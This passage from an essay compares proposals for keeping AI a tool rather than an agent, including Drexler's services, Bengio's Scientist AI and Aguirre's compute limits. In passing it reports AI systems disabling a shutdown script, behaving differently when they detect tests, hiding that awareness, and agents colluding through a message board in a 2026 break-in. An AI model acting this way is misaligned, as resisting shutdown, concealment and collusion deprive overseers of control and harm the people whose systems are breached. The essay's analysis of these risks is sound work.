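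In a talk shortly before OpenAI traced the break-in, Narayanan gave a different reason to expect people to stay in charge. His team measured whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and fail in ways that people can repair. Over about two years, the agents' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. For now, he says, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes, but not all three. He compares future office workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the heavy lifting.

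Unreliability gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but that reason will weaken as reliability improves, as Narayanan hopes it will. The crane is a less convincing comparison because an AI agent, unlike a crane, may look for the key when a locked gate blocks its way. Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI that greatly improves itself. He and Kapoor don't expect one soon. In August they reported early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *at a glance*, a list of their essays.

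The prediction that AI will remain a tool now depends heavily on what companies do. AI may well remain a tool if developers limit its access, watch what it does and act on warnings. In the summer of 2026, one leading developer did not do these things well enough.

### Mindless tools

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes AI systems as tools without consciousness, feeling or even the slightest sense of their place in the world. She argues that "superhuman" is therefore the wrong word for them. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people, and the British code-breaking machine Colossus did not become superhuman during the Second World War by working faster than people could. The word suits Superman, who has human hopes and doubts as well as extra strength.

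At a conference in 2023, Vallor complained to Bengio that people do much more than complete tasks. He asked whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. His reply concerns what machines could do in principle, so they may both be right.

The better reply about control is that a system can interfere with people's aims without having feelings. Smallpox had none, and the programs that disabled Palisade's shutdown script may have had none either. Vallor's claim about a sense of place is also too broad. Language models may experience nothing, but they can often detect that they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result.

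Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting unpredictable systems into critical infrastructure is dangerous and that governments urgently need to regulate them better. Her main fear is that people will come to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines. People who see themselves that way will hand over decisions more readily, which makes passive loss of control more likely.

### Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski argued in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that intelligence may not bring control even over a cat. Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, however well he understood cats. Ceglowski anticipated the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replied that an AI system on a server has no body either and that Einstein, who was physically able, would have fared no better. He also cited Australia's 1932 war on emus,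 in which soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the birds.

Ceglowski is right that intelligence doesn't let anyone command another creature at will, but owners still get their cats to the vet. They leave the carrier open for a week with food inside, use a towel, or ask the vet for a sedative. People also decide whether most pet cats will ever have kittens. The emus lost in the end too, because after the soldiers gave up, the government paid hunters a bounty, and they claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. In both cases people succeeded by planning, using tools and paying others to help, which took longer than Ceglowski's examples allow.

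Ceglowski's point about bodies was stronger in 2016 than it is now. He assumed that an AI system would have to achieve its goals by talking to people. AI agents can now run commands on other computers, and much of what people depend on is connected to a computer. Agents still need people for most physical work, so banks may be more exposed to them than cats are.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

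If AI won't stay a tool on its own, people could try to build it as one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only shows them to him. A tool in his sense uses its data to work out which action would produce the most of some quantity, then explains the result, including likely side effects and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action.

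Karnofsky's tool lacks agency because it never takes the action it recommends. It could still be very general, and might know a great deal about power. It would be useless for tasks that move too quickly for a person to approve each action, like steering a car, and tedious for work with thousands of small steps. A program could turn the tool back into an agent just by repeatedly carrying out the recommended action and adding the result to the data set D. Language models are made into agents with a similar loop.

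Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied a month later. He argued that Google Maps seems safe largely because its users know what they want from a route and can judge the one they get. A plan to cure a disease could have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read. The tool has to choose which ones to mention, and it must know what people care about to choose well. If it left out one important side effect, a person could carry out a disastrous plan in good faith.

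Language models have weakened part of this reply, because they are good at guessing what a reader would want to know. Most would mention that a treatment causes blindness. But they may not always report what they know. Mythos 5.1, for example, recognised tests without saying so. Yudkowsky's point about checking has held up better. A bookkeeper who follows a 20-step plan without understanding it is taking the actions that the tool can't take itself.

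Still, Karnofsky's proposal would remove some dangers. An adviser that can only display text cannot break into a company, and people have a chance to refuse its advice. Karnofsky later came to see advanced AI as one of the most serious risks, and made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not be content with tools for long. One reason is that a firm whose AI system trades, answers customers or repairs software by itself will outpace a rival that has an employee approve each step. The rival can respond by having the employee approve steps faster and check them less, or by letting the AI act without approval.

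Gwern's other reason is that systems that act learn better. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a substance on a scale of 1,000 doses. A system that chooses each experiment can start with the middle dose and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten tests. If the doses arrive in random order, the system has to wait until it has seen the two on either side of the boundary, which takes about 667 tests on average. Small acts of agency such as choosing what to look at, which calculation to run next or which method to try on a problem bring a similar advantage.

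The second argument makes the distinction between tools and agents harder to maintain, because a developer who wants a better adviser has a reason to train it by letting it act. The argument doesn't show that AI needs wide access to the world, since a system can choose its own experiments inside a simulator or a sealed laboratory, as AlphaZero chose its own moves.

The market has mostly moved from tools to agents, as Gwern expected. ChatGPT began as a program that only produced text, and OpenAI now gives agents research tasks that last for hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also foresaw this pressure, calling work done "end-to-end" by AI "an ever-present temptation". But they expected the added risk to hold companies back, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They noted that the cautious Waymo did well in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber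 sold its self-driving unit.

That check works when the careless company suffers the harm itself, but in July 2026 much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in many older industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where firms saved money by endangering others until regulation made them pay. Their own examples therefore suggest that market forces alone won't keep AI a tool.

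### Drexler's services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative that accepts automation. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services," a large collection of systems that together can do almost any task, including developing new systems. Each service has a bounded job, such as translating a document or testing a design, with a limited budget and a deadline. For a bridge, one service might propose plans, others would look for weaknesses, and an engineer would choose among the plans.

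Drexler's proposal excludes any system with broad goals that last beyond its task. A design service's goal doesn't depend on the service still running next year, so it has much less reason to resist being switched off. The drawback is that knowledge gets lost between services. A service that has worked for a week on a bridge's foundations may gather information about the soil that never reaches the service choosing the steel. A single agent that remembered the whole project would avoid this. A user can get something close to such an agent by giving the services a shared memory and a coordinator with a long-term goal.

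AI has developed only partly as Drexler imagined. The leading systems are general models, not thousands of specialised ones, but companies often run them as separate copies with one task each. OpenAI's agents in July resembled bounded services in this respect, until a message board linked their work into one long project.

Drexler had considered this sort of collusion and argued that it becomes harder when systems differ from one another and people limit what the systems can communicate. OpenAI's agents were a poor test of that remedy, because nearly all the attackers ran on the same model. The break-in still shows that giving each agent a small task achieves little unless the barriers between agents also hold.

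### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to leave out goals as well as agency. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change anything. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. To find the probability of an outcome y in a situation x, given data D, it would compute

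P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D),

which adds up the predictions of every theory T, each weighted by how probable the data make it. Simpler theories start with more weight.

Suppose fish are dying in a river. The data make it 70% likely that a factory is leaking poison and 30% likely that the water is too warm. Closing the factory would save the fish with probability 0.9 if poison is the cause and 0.1 if warm water is. The system should put the chance that closing the factory would save the fish at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. It should give the same answer to the factory's owner and to the people who fish there, whereas a model trained to please might give each the answer they hoped for.

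Real problems have too many possible theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to propose each theory roughly in proportion to its probability. Training would push the network toward one correct set of probabilities, regardless of how people later used its answers. The system would also treat each sentence it reads as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as behavior to imitate. It could then learn from a politician's speech without adopting the politician's ambitions.

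Predictions can still affect what they describe. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system forecasts 10%, but a forecast of 99% makes customers panic and raises the chance to 99%. Either forecast is accurate once people have heard it. A common scoring rule gives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. The average penalty is about 0.33 for the 10% forecast and about 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event would therefore do better by causing the panic.

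For such cases, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer, and scoring it only on the occasions when nobody did. Bengio and colleagues likewise want to keep the effects of the system's answers out of its training. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world slightly different from the one its readers live in.

A Scientist AI could not run a company or carry out its own experiments, though it could suggest which experiments would be most informative. A user could turn it into an agent with a short program that queries it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal, then takes the most promising one. If asked how to stay in business, the Scientist AI might suggest ways to mislead a regulator, even though it had no goal of misleading anyone.

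Bengio and colleagues plan to use the same ability as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If each action may carry a risk of up to one in 10,000, an agent could cause about 100 harmful events in a million actions without exceeding the limit. The guardrail would also have to detect harmful plans whose individual steps look harmless.

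The 2025 proposal is a research plan rather than a description of a finished system. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to pursue it. None of the leading models of late 2026 is a Scientist AI, so nobody knows whether a network trained this way would match them in capability or stay free of goals at their size.

### Aguirre's limits

Users and companies can easily turn tools into agents, so Aguirre wants the law to prevent this. His version of tool AI can have high autonomy, generality or intelligence, or any two of these, but not all three. This allows a brilliant adviser that doesn't act, or a self-driving car that only drives. It rules out an AI that can do any job unsupervised, which is the product many AI companies most want to sell. Aguirre thinks tools could deliver most of the benefits people hope for, in medicine for example, without such an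 AI.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes hard limits on computation of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A system running at the second limit would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as the first allows. Companies would have to account for their large stocks of AI chips so that governments could enforce the limits. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Safety requirements would increase with the number of these properties a system had, and simple tools would face few.

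Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Suppose governments limited how much computing could be used to train a model. At that rate, a model trained at the limit two years later would match one that had originally needed eight times as much computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold abilities steady.

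In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan raise a more basic objection to such restrictions. Countries could control nuclear weapons partly because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI, since the methods are well known and freely available models are only months behind the best. They argue that governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to make the restrictions work, including licences for models and control over what researchers publish. They would rather strengthen the likely targets, such as by helping hospitals and power grids find and repair flaws in their software.

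Aguirre answers that advanced chips are a bottleneck because only a few companies can make them. That is a good reply for training, since the largest models need enormous numbers of these chips. It doesn't help as much with users who turn a tool into an agent. Once a capable model is freely available, someone can run it in a loop and give it a bank account, using a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained it. Limits on training could delay more capable models, but they wouldn't stop people from turning existing ones into agents.

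Those people can be held liable, and the two sides nearly agree on this. Kapoor and Narayanan also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to restrict its agents closely, and perhaps to sell an AI adviser instead where an agent isn't worth the risk. But liability depends on a court that can make the company pay, so it would have been of some use to Hugging Face but would be of no use after a strict loss of control.
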